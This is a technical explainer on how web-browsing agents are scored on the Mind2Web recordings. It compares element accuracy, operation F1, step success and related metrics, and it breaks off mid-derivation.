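# Evaluating web-browsing agents on real websites: why element accuracy and step success can disagree

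## How a browser agent acts and how a recorded task is graded

A browser agent is a program in which a language model operates websites on a person's behalf. The person states a goal in ordinary words, such as renting a truck at the lowest rate, and the agent clicks, types and selects its way through the site until it finishes or gives up. Researchers can test an agent by running it on the live site and checking the outcome, or by showing it pages saved from a human's visit and comparing its choice on each page with the human's. Saved pages, unlike live sites, stay the same from one test to the next, and since 2023 tests on them have had a standard set of four scores. These measure how often the agent picks the right item on the page, how closely its operation on that item matches the human's, how often both are right, and how often a whole task is right. An agent can do well on one score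 and poorly on another, and which of two agents ranks higher can depend on the score used.

### What the agent receives and returns

At each step the agent receives the task, the current page and a list of the actions so far, and it returns one action. Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, write this as

$$a_t = \pi(s_t, T, \{a_1, a_2, \dots, a_{t-1}\}), \qquad a_t = (e, o, v)$$

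where $T$ is the task, $s_t$ the page at step $t$ and $\pi$ the agent. The element $e$ is one item on the page that a user can act on, such as a button, a link or a text field. The operation $o$ is a click, typing, or a selection from a menu. Typing and selecting also need a value $v$, the text to enter or the option to choose. Scoring programs join $o$ and $v$ into a single string, for example TYPE New York City, so "operation" from here on means the two together.

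An agent can receive a page as code, a screenshot, or both. The code (HTML) lists every element, but it is long. In *MIND2WEB*, Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) counted an average of 1,135 elements per saved page. One page that Zheng and colleagues measured had 423 elements, and its code came to 186,490 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. A screenshot of the same page took 1,445 tokens. The screenshot also shows layout and images, which the code alone leaves out.

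A screenshot has no list of elements to choose from, so an agent that works from one must identify elements another way. *Bel* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that see only the screenshot and answer with a type of action and, for a click, a pair of coordinates. Zheng and colleagues' agent looks at the screenshot, describes its next action in words, and then matches the description to an element in the code. Other agents read the accessibility tree, an outline of the page that the browser generates, which gives each element's role and name. *Region4Web* (Kwon and Lee, 2026) starts from that tree and groups its elements by purpose.

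Agents that read a page's code usually choose from a shortlist of its elements. In the original design by Deng and colleagues, a small model ranks all the elements and keeps the top 50. A larger model then answers multiple-choice questions, each offering five elements and a "none" option, until one element is left or it has rejected them all. The right element made the top 50 on 85 to 89% of test steps, depending on the test set. On the rest, the larger model could not answer correctly. Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) use a shortlist of only ten in *Beyond Self-Reflection*, and a step scores zero on every measure if the right element isn't on the list. They point out that such a zero is not evidence that the model making the choice reasoned badly.

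### The recordings

The standard measures come from Mind2Web, a dataset by Deng and colleagues. It contains 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites popular in the United States, with an average of 7.3 actions per task. Each task includes a recorded human demonstration with a snapshot of the page at every step.

Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, proposed the tasks and then carried them out. The researchers asked them for goals rather than instructions, so a task might ask for tomorrow's weather in New York without mentioning a search box. At each step, the worker picked an element and then an operation from a menu, and the recording tool then performed the action in the browser. The dataset counts hovering and pressing Enter as clicks. For actions that would affect other people, such as posting a comment or scheduling an appointment, the worker could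 choose a fake click, which the tool recorded but did not carry out.

Mind2Web's recordings are cleaner than ordinary web use. Workers explored each site beforehand, closing pop-ups and solving CAPTCHAs so that neither would appear during the recording. The benchmark therefore doesn't penalize an agent that can't close a pop-up. After the recording, the researchers checked all 2,411 demonstrations, discarding 61, cutting unnecessary steps from 187, and rewording the task in 390 to match what the worker had done.

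Kwon and Lee used the recordings to study how pages change, and found that 78% of consecutive pairs of actions happen on the same page. In just over half of the steps within a page, the action neither added nor removed any elements. In those steps, the list of earlier actions is an important clue to how far the task has progressed.

Three test sets, or splits, measure how well an agent copes with the unfamiliar. A fourth part of the data is for training.

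| Split | What is new to an agent trained on Mind2Web | Tasks in the 2023 release | Tasks in the 2024 version with screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | – | 1,009 | 1,009 |
| Cross-Task | The task, on a website that occurs in training | 252 | 177 |
| Cross-Website | The website, in a familiar domain | 177 | 142 |
| Cross-Domain | The whole domain (information sites and services) | 912 | 694 |

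The last column describes Multimodal-Mind2Web. Zheng and colleagues made it by pairing each page's code with its screenshot and having people check that the elements were visible and the page had rendered properly. The test sets shrank in the process, so scores on the two versions don't cover the same tasks. (Both columns contain the number 177, but for different splits.) The models that Deng and colleagues tested did best on new tasks from familiar websites, where step scores averaged more than ten points higher than on the other two splits. New websites and new domains were about equally hard, which suggests that unfamiliar page designs caused more of the difficulty than unfamiliar subjects.

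Researchers still report results on this data in 2026. Fan and colleagues raised the step success of a small screenshot agent from 38.0% to 50.8%, averaged over the three splits, by having a second model choose among the agent's candidate actions. *Why Generate a Click?* (2026) tests on the same splits. Zhu and colleagues report all four measures on each split, but their agent first builds a memory of lessons by attempting the same tasks they later test it on, so the splits no longer test that agent on anything new.

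### Four scores for one recording

The four measures are:

- **Element accuracy:** the share of steps on which the agent picks an element in the acceptable set, meaning the human's element or one that counts as equivalent.
- **Operation F1:** the average word overlap between the agent's operation and the recorded one, including any text.
- **Step success rate:** the share of steps on which both the element and the whole operation are correct.
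- **Offline task success:** the share of recorded tasks on which every step is correct.

The grader tests the agent on each step separately instead of having it carry out the whole task. At each step, the agent sees the page as the human found it and the recorded history, which is the list of the human's earlier actions. Whatever the agent answered at step 1, at step 2 it sees the page and history that the human's step 1 produced, so a mistake affects only that step's score. The step scores therefore estimate how often the agent chooses well when every earlier step has gone right, which is easier than continuing from its own choices. *Web Agents with World Models* (2024) follows the same protocol.

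Offline task success counts a task as successful only if all of these separate answers are correct. This test is strict and odd because the agent has no chance to notice a mistake and go back. Zheng and colleagues left it out of their offline results for that reason and measured task completion on live websites.

The four scores can differ widely. In an invented example, the task is to book a table for two in New York City at 7 p.m., and the human did it in four steps.

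| Step | Recorded action | Agent's action | Element | Operation F1 | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Location field: TYPE New York City | Location field: TYPE New York | right | 0.857 | fails |
| 2 | Party-size menu: SELECT 2 people | Party-size menu: CLICK | right | 0 | fails |
| 3 | 7:00 PM button: CLICK | 7:30 PM button: CLICK | wrong | 1 | fails |
| 4 | Reserve button: CLICK | Reserve button: CLICK | right | 1 | succeeds |

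The figures in the F1 column follow the rule that *SkillLens* (2026) gives for Mind2Web's evaluator. The program splits each operation at the spaces and treats it as a set of words. If $A$ is the recorded set and $\hat{A}$ the agent's, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|A \cap \hat{A}|}{|A| + |\hat{A}|}$$

At step 1, the agent's set has three words (TYPE, New, York) and the recorded set has four. They share three, so the operation score is 2 × 3 / (3 + 4) = 0.857. The step fails because step success requires a score of exactly 1, although the shorter text might well have brought up the same restaurants on a real booking site.

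At step 2, the operation scores zero because CLICK shares no words with SELECT 2 people. The agent may have chosen CLICK only to open the menu. When a worker chose to click on a drop-down menu of this kind, the recording tool turned the click into a selection and asked which option the worker wanted. An agent that chooses to click, as the worker did, therefore scores zero for the operation.

Step 3 is the reverse case. The agent clicks the wrong time, but its operation matches the human's because both clicked, and operation F1 ignores which element was clicked. Step 4 then counts as a full success because the agent sees the page from the human's recording, where seven o'clock is already chosen. On a live site, the same click in step 4 would have reserved a table for half past seven.

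Three of the four elements are right, so element accuracy is 75%. Operation F1 is (0.857 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 4, or 71%. One of the four steps is fully correct, so step success is 25% and offline task success is 0.

### From one task to a test set

To get from single recordings to a published score, Deng and colleagues average twice: first over the steps of each task, then over the tasks. With $M$ tasks, $n_i$ steps in task $i$, and $s_{ij}$ the score at step $j$ of that task, the result is

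$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i}s_{ij}$$

Every task has the same weight, however long it is. Suppose the restaurant agent also attempts a twelve-step task and gets nine steps fully right, a step success of 75%. Its average by task is (25 + 75) / 2 = 50%. Pooling all sixteen steps gives 10 / 16, or 62.5%. Averaging by task counts a step in the short task three times as much as a step in the long one, so an agent that does worse on long tasks scores higher this way than it would with pooled steps. The two conventions are easy to mix up, and the formulas in *SkillLens* use the second, a single average over all the steps.

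Scores also depend on which steps are counted. According to the dataset card by OSU NLP Group, the Ohio State University team behind Mind2Web, the list of correct elements for a step can be empty because the program that cleans up the page code sometimes removes them. *Why Generate a Click?* has a similar problem with screenshots because it shows its agent one window of each page, and for 372 steps no window can show the correct element. Its basic test set of 6,046 steps leaves these out, but one of its analyses adds them back as failures. With all steps pooled, adding them would lower a score of 50% to 47%.

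Such differences make it risky to compare scores across papers. In 2023 Deng and colleagues ran GPT-4 on 50 Cross-Task recordings and measured 41.6% element accuracy and 36.2% step success. UK Government BEIS's *Mind2Web*, a software version of the test that its maintainers were still updating in December 2025, lists 56.7% and 41.7% for GPT-4 on the same split. The 2023 run covered only a sample of the tasks, and the two runs may also have used different versions of GPT-4. The programmer who wrote the software version suspects that the multiple-choice format favors models trained on it, but offers this as a non-specialist's opinion.

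The 2026 scores fit that suspicion. Deng and colleagues trained Flan-T5-XL on the 1,009 training tasks in 2023, and it reached 52.0% step success on the Cross-Task split. MiniMax-M2.1, the much newer general-purpose model that Zhu and colleagues use, reached 34.2% on its own and 43.2% with its memory. The older model had trained on recordings from the same websites, and it chose from 50 candidates while the newer one chose from ten, so the lower scores don't show that agents got worse in three years.

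## Element accuracy: when a click counts as on target

Several elements on a web page can do the same thing. For example, a button usually contains a separate element for its text, and clicking either has the same effect. A grader that accepted only the element the human clicked would mark many good choices wrong, so Mind2Web accepts a set of elements at each step. An agent's element accuracy depends on how the grader builds this set and on whether the agent's options included any element from it.

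### The acceptable set

Deng and colleagues build the set from the element that the worker picked during the recording:

1. Start from the worker's element. If it is clickable, stop there. If not, go up through the elements that contain it and stop at the nearest clickable one.
2. Accept the element reached in this way, called the top-level element.
3. Accept every visible element nested inside it in the page's code, as long as it also lies within the top-level element's bounding box, the rectangle that the element occupies on the screen.

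For example, in one step of *Mind2Web test*, a copy of the test labels on Hugging Face, an accepted element is a button containing the text "Change Location". A flag on the button shows that the worker picked something else, presumably the text. The bounding-box condition in rule 3 excludes elements such as a menu that belongs to a button in the code but opens below it on the page.

Deng and colleagues manually checked 100 cases in which the top-level element differed from the worker's. They reported that the check supported the rule but gave no error count. Even if all 100 cases were right, the true error rate could be as high as about 3% at the 95% confidence level. The check also could reveal only elements that the rule wrongly accepts, not valid ones that it leaves out, such as a second link elsewhere on the page that leads to the same place.

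The third rule can also accept wrong elements. Suppose a whole product card is clickable and contains a heart icon that saves the product to a wish list. If the worker clicked the product's name to open its page, the rule as written also accepts the heart, because it is a visible element inside the card.

Shen, Jain and colleagues (2024) describe Mind2Web's labels differently in *ScribeAgent*, which presents an agent built on a language model trained on recordings of people's work in web applications. They report that the labels contain only the outermost element, so the grader rejects the elements inside it. The released data mostly support Deng and colleagues' account. According to OSU NLP Group's dataset card, each step has a list of correct elements, with one flag for the worker's original element and another for the top-level one. A list of only outermost elements would hardly need both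 flags. *Why Generate a Click?* uses the same labels and counts every listed element in view as correct.

Shen and colleagues may still have seen real cases of the problem. The cleaning that sometimes empties a step's list removes invisible elements and those with little meaning of their own, leaving about half the elements on the average page, or 580. If it removes the text element inside a button, that element is no longer on the list, although the rule would have accepted it. An agent that reads the cleaned code cannot choose the missing element, but ScribeAgent might, because it prunes pages by its own rules.

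To measure how much the original labels lowered scores, Shen and colleagues added the children and grandchildren of each correct element to the labels. When ScribeAgent worked with Mind2Web's shortlist, its element accuracy rose by at most 0.6 points. But in this setup, a program had already replaced the agent's choice with the highest-ranked element that contained it, so most of the children had been replaced by their parents before grading. The small gain therefore doesn't show how often the original labels reject children.

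### When the right element is not on the shortlist

Cleaning is the first of two filters that can remove the right element before the agent chooses. It kept the target on 94.7% of the steps in the training data. The second filter is the ranker, the small model that draws up the shortlist. The share of steps on which an acceptable element makes the list is a ceiling on element accuracy:

$$\text{element accuracy} = R \times A$$

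Here $R$ is that share, and $A$ is the agent's accuracy on those steps. Dividing the published element accuracy of Flan-T5-XL, the best of the 2023 models, by $R$ gives only a rough value for $A$, because the published accuracies are averages over tasks.

| Split | Right element in the top 50 ($R$) | Flan-T5-XL's element accuracy | Accuracy when the right element was there ($A$) |
|---|---|---|---|
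| Cross-Task | 88.9% | 55.1% | 62% |
| Cross-Website | 85.3% | 42.0% | 49% |
| Cross-Domain | 85.7% | 42.1% | 49% |

The ranker accounts for little of the drop on unfamiliar websites. If it had done as well there as on the Cross-Task split, Flan-T5-XL's element accuracy would have risen from 42.0% to about 44%, still 11 points below its Cross-Task score. Flan-T5-XL was worse at choosing from the list on those websites. The ceilings may be a little lower than those in the table. If the ranker's figures leave out steps whose target had already been lost in cleaning, the Cross-Task ceiling is nearer 84%.

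A shorter candidate list can greatly lower the ceiling on element accuracy. When Deng and colleagues took the ranker's first choice as the answer, it was right on 26.8% of Cross-Task steps. The ceiling is therefore about 27% for a list of one and 89% for a list of 50, with a list of ten somewhere between. They gave GPT-4 only ten candidates to save money. GPT-4's 41.6% and Flan-T5-XL's 55.1% on Cross-Task therefore have different ceilings, and part of the gap may come from the ranker.

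An agent can also score zero on a step by declining to choose an element. GPT-3.5 reached only 20.3% on the Cross-Task split, less than the ranker alone. Deng and colleagues found that it tended to pick the "none" option on the grounds that the task could not be finished on the current page. This was often true, since most tasks span several pages, but the agent only had to choose the next element to act on. Element accuracy counts a refusal as a wrong click, although on a live site a refusal would usually do less harm.

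UK Government BEIS's software version of the test reuses the original ranker's scores, so results for models tested with it in 2026 still depend on that ranker, a small model trained in 2023. Its documentation names the training split as the default in one place and Cross-Domain in another. The ranker was trained on the training split and probably does better on it, so a score from this software is hard to interpret without knowing which split was used.

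*Why Generate a Click?* does not use the ranker. The program places each window so that the correct element is in view, then draws up to 64 candidates, consisting of the correct elements and a random selection of others. No window can show the target in 372 steps: 86 in the Cross-Task split, 46 in Cross-Website and 240 in Cross-Domain. If these steps count as failures, the highest possible scores are 93.6%, 95.5% and 94.1%, respectively, all higher than with the ranker.

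The choice is probably easier too, because a ranker fills its shortlist with the elements that look most relevant to the task, while most elements drawn at random have nothing to do with it. Under this procedure, the larger model in *Why Generate a Click?*, with 8 billion parameters, reached 54.3% element accuracy on the Cross-Task split. Flan-T5-XL reached almost the same figure, 55.1%, but this doesn't show that the models are equally good at finding elements, because they had different candidates, accuracy ceilings and views of the page.

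### Exact match and calibrated exact match

Evaluators can count steps with no available target as failures or leave them out. Shen and colleagues report results both ways for ScribeAgent, and the choice reverses some of their comparisons. They tested the agent on 1,200 workflows recorded with Scribe, a program that turns a person's actions on a website into a written guide.

The code of a page can be longer than the model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once. Shen and colleagues therefore cut the code into pieces that fit. In testing they gave the model the last piece, since an agent doesn't know in advance where the target is. With a window of 32K (about 32,000) tokens, the target was missing on 25% of the test data. They then computed two scores:

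- **Exact match:** the share of all steps on which the model picks the recorded element.
- **Calibrated exact match:** the same share, counting only the steps on which the target was in the piece that the model read.

Both scores count only the recorded element as correct, so they are stricter than Mind2Web's element accuracy. They are related in the same way as before, with exact match equal to calibrated exact match times the share of steps with a visible target. The last column below gives that share, calculated from the two scores.

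| Model | Context window | Exact match | Calibrated exact match | Target visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 32K | 29.34% | 38.72% | 76% |
| Qwen2 7B | 65K | 31.42% | 36.22% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 32K | 31.76% | 41.89% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 65K | 33.96% | 39.15% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 32K | 32.98% | 43.51% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 65K | 36.16% | 41.69% | 87% |

For all three models, the longer window raised exact match and lowered calibrated exact match. The ranking of two different models can also depend on the metric. The 14B model with the long window scores a point higher than the 32B model with the short one on exact match, but more than four points lower on calibrated exact match.

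Shen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the lower calibrated scores. The way these models encode each token's position may work less well on long inputs, and longer code contains more elements to confuse with the target. But the two calibrated scores also cover different steps. The steps that become visible only at 65K come from longer pages, which may be harder. If the 7B model did exactly as well as before on the steps that were already visible and got 19% of the newly visible steps right, its exact match would rise by the observed 2.08 points and its calibrated score would fall as observed. The averages can't show which explanation is correct.

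Exact match is the better guide for choosing an agent, because a user gains nothing from an agent that would have chosen well on a page it couldn't read. Calibrated exact match is more useful for finding out whether a model needs better judgment or a longer context window, if the models being compared saw the same steps. That condition can fail unnoticed. On the full test set, GPT-4o scored 15.24% on exact match and 16.02% on the calibrated version, which implies that the target was visible to it 95% of the time. The smaller ScribeAgent model scored 34.96% and 46.42%, which implies 75%. GPT-4o scored much lower on both metrics even though it apparently saw more of the targets.

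The exact-match and calibrated scores converge as context windows grow. On a sample of 500 workflows with a 128K window, the smaller ScribeAgent model scored 47.6% on exact match and 50.1% on the calibrated version. However, increasing the window from 32K to 65K made the models about four times slower.

### Clicks given as coordinates

When an agent returns a point on a screenshot, a grader can check whether the point falls inside the target's bounding box or close enough to where the human clicked. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (Yu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses both tests on recordings of phone apps. Its grounding score covers only clicks and accepts any point within 14% of the screen's width from the recorded one. Its step success rate requires a click to land in the target's box.

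A click can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a phone app has four tabs of equal width along the bottom of the screen, and the human clicked the center of the second. The edge of that tab is 12.5% of the screen's width away, so a click 13% of the screen's width to the right lands on the third tab and opens the wrong page, but it passes the grounding test. In a list whose rows span the screen, if the human clicked the left end of a row and the agent clicks the middle, the agent opens the correct item but fails the grounding test.

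A tolerance meant for phones would be far too loose on a desktop page. The "Change Location" button from *Mind2Web test* is 146 pixels wide and 34 high, on a screenshot 1,280 pixels wide. A tolerance of 14 percent of the screenshot's width would be 179 pixels, so a click could miss the button by 160 pixels vertically and still count as on target.

The two scores that Yu and colleagues report can move in opposite directions. They built a model that chooses among an agent's candidate actions and added it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. On AndroidControl, a set of recorded Android tasks, the grounding score fell from 60.78% to 60.50% while step success rose from 57.25% to 61.13%. This is partly because of the tolerance, but also because step success counts typing and scrolling, and the added model can switch to another candidate action but can't correct a click's coordinates.

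The boxes of elements on a web page also overlap. *Why Generate a Click?* reports that on 82% of its Mind2Web test steps, a larger candidate encloses the correct element's box. Any point inside the correct element is also inside the larger one, so the point alone doesn't identify a single element. GUI-Actor, a screenshot agent the paper compares against, resolves this by choosing the smallest candidate that contains the point.

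With a box test, the grader doesn't need to tell nested elements apart, because any point inside the correct box passes. An agent that names elements has to distinguish the inner element from the outer one, and it fails if it names a container beyond the top-level element, even when clicking the container's center would have hit the target. Element accuracy is therefore a somewhat harder test for agents that name elements than for agents that return coordinates.

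## Operation F1: when the action and its text count as correct

Operation F1 grades what the agent does to the element it picks, which element accuracy doesn't cover. For example, an agent that finds the departure field on an airline's site still has to type the right city. The metric counts the words that the agent's operation shares with the human's. But most recorded operations are clicks, which have no text, so an agent can get a high operation F1 without typing anything.

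### Precision, recall and F1

The F1 formula used in the restaurant example combines two simpler measures, precision and recall, which Zhu and colleagues define separately. If $T_p$ is the set of words in the agent's operation and $T_r$ the set in the recorded one, then

$$P = \frac{|T_p \cap T_r|}{|T_p|}, \qquad R = \frac{|T_p \cap T_r|}{|T_r|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision, $P$, is the share of the agent's words that are in the recording. Recall, $R$, is the share of the recording's words that the agent produced. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. Suppose the recorded operation is TYPE Brooklyn, and the agent types a paragraph instead. If its operation has 20 different words, including both recorded words, its recall is 1, but its precision is only 0.1 and its F1 is 0.18.

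For a recorded click, the set contains the single word CLICK. An agent scores 1 if it clicks and 0 if it types or selects, so F1 on these steps is the same as plain accuracy. When the recorded action is typing or selecting, an agent can earn partial credit in the F1 average, but a step counts as successful only if its F1 is exactly 1.

The operation's name counts as a word, so it contributes some of the partial credit. An agent that types Boston instead of Denver gets 0.5 because both operations contain TYPE. If the predicted and correct texts each have $k$ distinct words and the agent gets one wrong, the score is $k/(k+1)$, so a wrong word lowers the score less in a longer text.

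*Ponder & Press* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead describes the measure as comparing only the text for typing and selecting. Under that description, Boston would score 0.

### Always answering "click"

In Wang and colleagues' agent, a general-purpose model uses the screenshot to choose the operation and describe the element, and a second model, the locator, finds that element's coordinates. This separation let them replace every operation with a click, without changing the elements, and grade the agent again.

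| Model choosing the operation | Split | Operation F1, own choice | Operation F1, always click | Step success, own choice | Step success, always click |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Cross-Task | 72.6% | 83.5% | 37.0% | 32.7% |
| GPT-4o | Cross-Website | 72.3% | 80.8% | 36.8% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4o | Cross-Domain | 71.6% | 83.8% | 39.4% | 35.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Cross-Task | 79.2% | 83.5% | 41.0% | 35.7% |
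| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Cross-Website | 76.2% | 80.8% | 36.2% | 30.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Cross-Domain | 79.0% | 83.8% | 40.4% | 35.1% |

Always clicking raised operation F1 and lowered step success in all six comparisons. Wang and colleagues therefore left operation F1 out of their main results and argued that step success should be the deciding measure.

An agent that always clicks scores 1 on every recorded click and 0 on every other step, so its operation F1 equals the share of clicks in the recordings. Between 16% and 19% of the steps are not clicks, depending on the split. *Why Generate a Click?* reports 781 clicks (80.3%), 120 typing steps (12.3%) and 72 selections (7.4%) for its Cross-Website test set. Its share of clicks is half a percentage point below Wang and colleagues' figure, probably because the paper pools the steps and leaves out those whose target no window can show.

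GPT-4o scored lower than the always-click agent because it often chose another action when the human clicked. In the Cross-Task split, it answered "click" on at most 87% of the recorded clicks (72.6 / 83.5), a limit that assumes it scored nothing on the other steps. Some of its other answers may have been sensible. In one recording by Deng and colleagues, the human types a departure city and then clicks the matching airport in a list. An agent that retyped the airport's full name at the second step would score 0, although this might work on the live site.

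Step success also drops only a little when an agent always clicks. The always-click agents kept 85% to 90% of their original step success, even though an agent that can't type is useless for most searches and forms.

Clicks are at least as common in other data. In *EntWorld* (2026), a test of agents on business software, they make up 74.5% of logged actions and typing makes up 7.9%. If entries for stopping and invalid answers are excluded, clicks make up 87%. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024) describes 3.1 million interactions collected by exploring web pages at random, of which 84.0% are clicks, 6.9% typing and 1.5% selections. Another 7.6% are hovers, which Mind2Web would count as clicks. Neither source measures how often people click, because models produced the first set of actions and random exploration produced the second. Still, they suggest that a single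 average over all actions would hide poor typing on other tests too.

Reporting each operation separately avoids the problem. *Why Generate a Click?* adds small classifiers to a language model. The classifiers choose the operation, the element and, where possible, the text from lists. The language model writes out the action when the classifiers' confidence is low. The results below are step success rates on the Cross-Website split for the smaller model, which has 4 billion parameters.

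| Recorded operation | Steps | Model alone | With classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 781 | 45.8% | 46.0% |
| Type | 120 | 24.2% | 33.3% |
| Select | 72 | 14.8% | 39.8% |
| All | 973 | 40.9% | 44.0% |

Nearly all of the overall gain of 3.1 points comes from the fifth of steps that aren't clicks, so it doesn't reflect a general improvement in ability. On menus, the classifier considers only the options of the menu it has chosen, while the model on its own has to find those options in a list covering the whole page. If evaluators gave the three operations equal weight in operation F1, an agent that always clicked would score only 33%.

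### Scores below the always-click line

The operation F1 scores that Deng and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues, and Zhu and colleagues report are all below Wang and colleagues' always-click score for the same split. But Zhu and colleagues give a step zero when the right element isn't on the shortlist, and an always-click agent would also score zero on those steps. The lower scores therefore don't show that all these agents chose operations worse than an always-click agent would.

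If the 2023 test used the same rule, and the shortlist was as likely to miss the target of a click as that of any other step, a fairer baseline is the always-click score times the share of steps with the right element on the shortlist. For Cross-Task this is 83.5% × 0.889, or about 74%, slightly below Flan-T5-XL's 75.7%. For Cross-Website and Cross-Domain the adjusted baselines are about 69% and 72%, above Flan-T5-XL's 65.2% and 66.5%. So the best of the 2023 models seems to have gained little or nothing over always clicking on this measure.

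### Ranking by operation and by element

In Zheng and colleagues' results for new tasks on familiar websites, operation F1 and element accuracy put the models in different orders.

| Model | Element accuracy | Operation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XL | 57.1% | 75.7% |
| BLIP-2-T5-XL | 50.1% | 77.0% |
| GPT-4V | 46.4% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4 (30 tasks) | 40.8% | 63.1% |
| CogAgent | 22.4% | 53.0% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 21.5% | 67.7% |
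| GPT-3.5 (30 tasks) | 19.4% | 59.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 9.7% | 65.6% |

LLaVA-1.5, a small model that reads images, is last on element accuracy but scores 2.5 points higher than GPT-4 on operation F1. That lead is weak evidence because GPT-4 was tested on only 30 tasks, averaging 7.6 steps each, so 2.5 points is about six steps. The gap in element accuracy is 31 points, or about 70 steps, which is much too large to be explained by the small sample. The two models score about the same on operation F1 even though GPT-4 picks the right element four times as often.

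The top two models were both trained on Mind2Web, and BLIP-2-T5-XL also takes the screenshot as input. It has higher operation F1 but lower element accuracy than the other model on all three splits, although the difference in element accuracy on Cross-Domain is only 0.2 points.

Deng and colleagues' results contain a similar reversal within one family of models. Of the three sizes of Flan-T5 they tested, the smallest, with 220 million parameters, had the highest operation F1 but the lowest element accuracy on every split. On Cross-Task, its operation F1 was 76.8%, compared with 75.7% for the largest version, while its element accuracy was 43.6%, compared with 55.1%.

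These reversals are possible because operation F1 does not depend on which element the agent picks. Wang and colleagues tested a version of their agent that always points at the center of the screen, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet choosing the operations. Its element accuracy on Cross-Task was 0.6%, compared with 46.7% for the full agent. Since the operations depend only on Claude, its operation F1 must have been the same as the full agent's, 79.2%.

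Operation F1 can still reveal a failure that element accuracy misses. In UK Government BEIS's software version of the test by Deng and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini had higher element accuracy than GPT-3.5 (42.9% against 30.5%) but a lower step success rate (17.4% against 19.6%). Its operation F1 was 31.3%, against 49.2% for GPT-3.5. Because clicks make up more than 80% of the steps, GPT-4o-mini must have failed to answer "click" on well over half of the recorded clicks. Trouble with typed text can't explain that. Refusals or badly formatted answers are more likely causes, since an answer of "none of the above" comes without an operation.

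### Near misses and wrong dates

The argument for partial credit is that websites often accept text that differs from the human's. People in Mind2Web's recordings type a city's name and choose from the suggestions that appear, so a longer or shorter version of the name may bring up the same list. Abbreviations can work too. Zheng and colleagues report that GPT-4V identified SJD as the code for the airport in Los Cabos. Many airline sites would accept either the code or the name, but the two share no words.

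But a small difference in text can ruin the task. A flight search will accept the wrong date without an error and return flights for the wrong day. A badly formatted entry is often less serious because the site may reject it and let the agent try again. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, GPT-4V identified a phone number as invalid because of its format and described how to correct it.

Word overlap doesn't separate harmless differences from serious ones. In the table below, the first three recorded operations come from Deng and colleagues' examples, and the rest is invented. The scores assume that the grader splits text only at spaces.

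| Recorded operation | Agent's operation | F1 | Likely result on a live site |
|---|---|---|---|
| TYPE SPRINGFIELD | TYPE Springfield, IL | 0.40 | Right city |
| TYPE SPRINGFIELD | TYPE San Diego | 0.40 | Wrong city |
| TYPE Brooklyn | TYPE Brooklyn NY | 0.80 | Right place |
| TYPE April 29 2023 | TYPE April 28 2023 | 0.75 | Wrong day |
| TYPE April 29 2023 | TYPE 04/29/2023 | 0.33 | Right day, if the field accepts the format |
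| TYPE Boston to Denver | TYPE Denver to Boston | 1.00 | Trip in the wrong direction |

"Springfield, IL" scores no better than "San Diego" because the comma stays attached to "Springfield", so the only shared word is TYPE. The wrong date scores more than twice as high as the right date written in another format.

Requiring an F1 of 1 fixes only some of this. It correctly fails the wrong date, but it also fails Brooklyn NY, and it passes the reversed trip because a set of words has no order. The strict rule is still better for actions such as bookings or payments, where passing an error is worse than failing a harmless variation. For a search box with suggestions, it probably gives the agent too low a score.

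### How other tests match text

Tests on Mind2Web in 2026 still compare words. Zhu and colleagues use the set formulas above, and *Why Generate a Click?* requires the operation and any text to match. This favors agents that copy the task's wording. The classifiers in *Why Generate a Click?*, which can pick a phrase from the task, raised step success on typing by 6 to 9 points, depending on the split.

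OmniACT, a 2024 test on desktop programs and websites, first checks whether an agent produced the right sequence of action types. If it did, the action score starts at 100% and loses points for misplaced clicks, wrong keys and wrong text. Wang and colleagues found that the published scoring program also penalized sequences that had already failed, so they recalculated the scores using the formula.

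With GPT-4o choosing the actions, the action score and the click penalty add up to 92.5% for each of the four locators tested. Wrong keys and text therefore lower the action score by 7.5 points, regardless of click accuracy. This 7.5-point loss isolates text errors better than operation F1 does, but it covers only the 30.9% of sequences that GPT-4o got right.

WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites, grades the finished task instead of comparing each typed entry with a human's, so the text an agent types into a search box affects the grade only if it changes the result. When a final answer can be worded in several ways, *Why Generate a Click?* uses GPT-5.5 to decide whether the answer is acceptable.

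## Step success: why it can reorder agents that element accuracy ranks

A step succeeds only if the agent picks an acceptable element and performs exactly the recorded operation on it. Step success is therefore never higher than element accuracy. The gap between them is the share of steps where the agent picks an acceptable element but gets the operation wrong. This share varies between agents, so an agent with higher element accuracy can still complete fewer steps. Published results contain several such reversals, though some are small enough to be due to chance.

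### The arithmetic

Let $e$ be element accuracy, $s$ step success, and $q$ the share of right-element steps on which the operation is also exactly right. Then

$$s = e \times q, \qquad q = \frac{s}{e}$$

The agent in the restaurant example found three of the four elements and got the operation right on one of those three, so its step success is 3/4 × 1/3, or 25%. The formula also holds exactly for scores averaged by task, because $e$ and $s$ are then both probabilities of success on a step chosen the same way, by picking a random task and then a random step within it.

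Suppose agent A finds more elements than agent B. B still has the higher step success if

$$\frac{q_B}{q_A} > \frac{e_A}{e_B}$$

If agent A has an element accuracy of 42% and agent B has 40%, A's relative lead is 5%. B overtakes A on step success if its $q$ is more than 5% higher than A's in relative terms, for example 0.95 against 0.90.

Without $q$, the separate scores only limit step success to a range. Let $o$ be exact operation accuracy, the share of all steps on which the operation is entirely right, whatever the element. Step success can't exceed either $e$ or $o$. It is lowest when the two kinds of error never fall on the same step, because then each error spoils a different step. The failures add up to $(1-e)+(1-o)$, which gives

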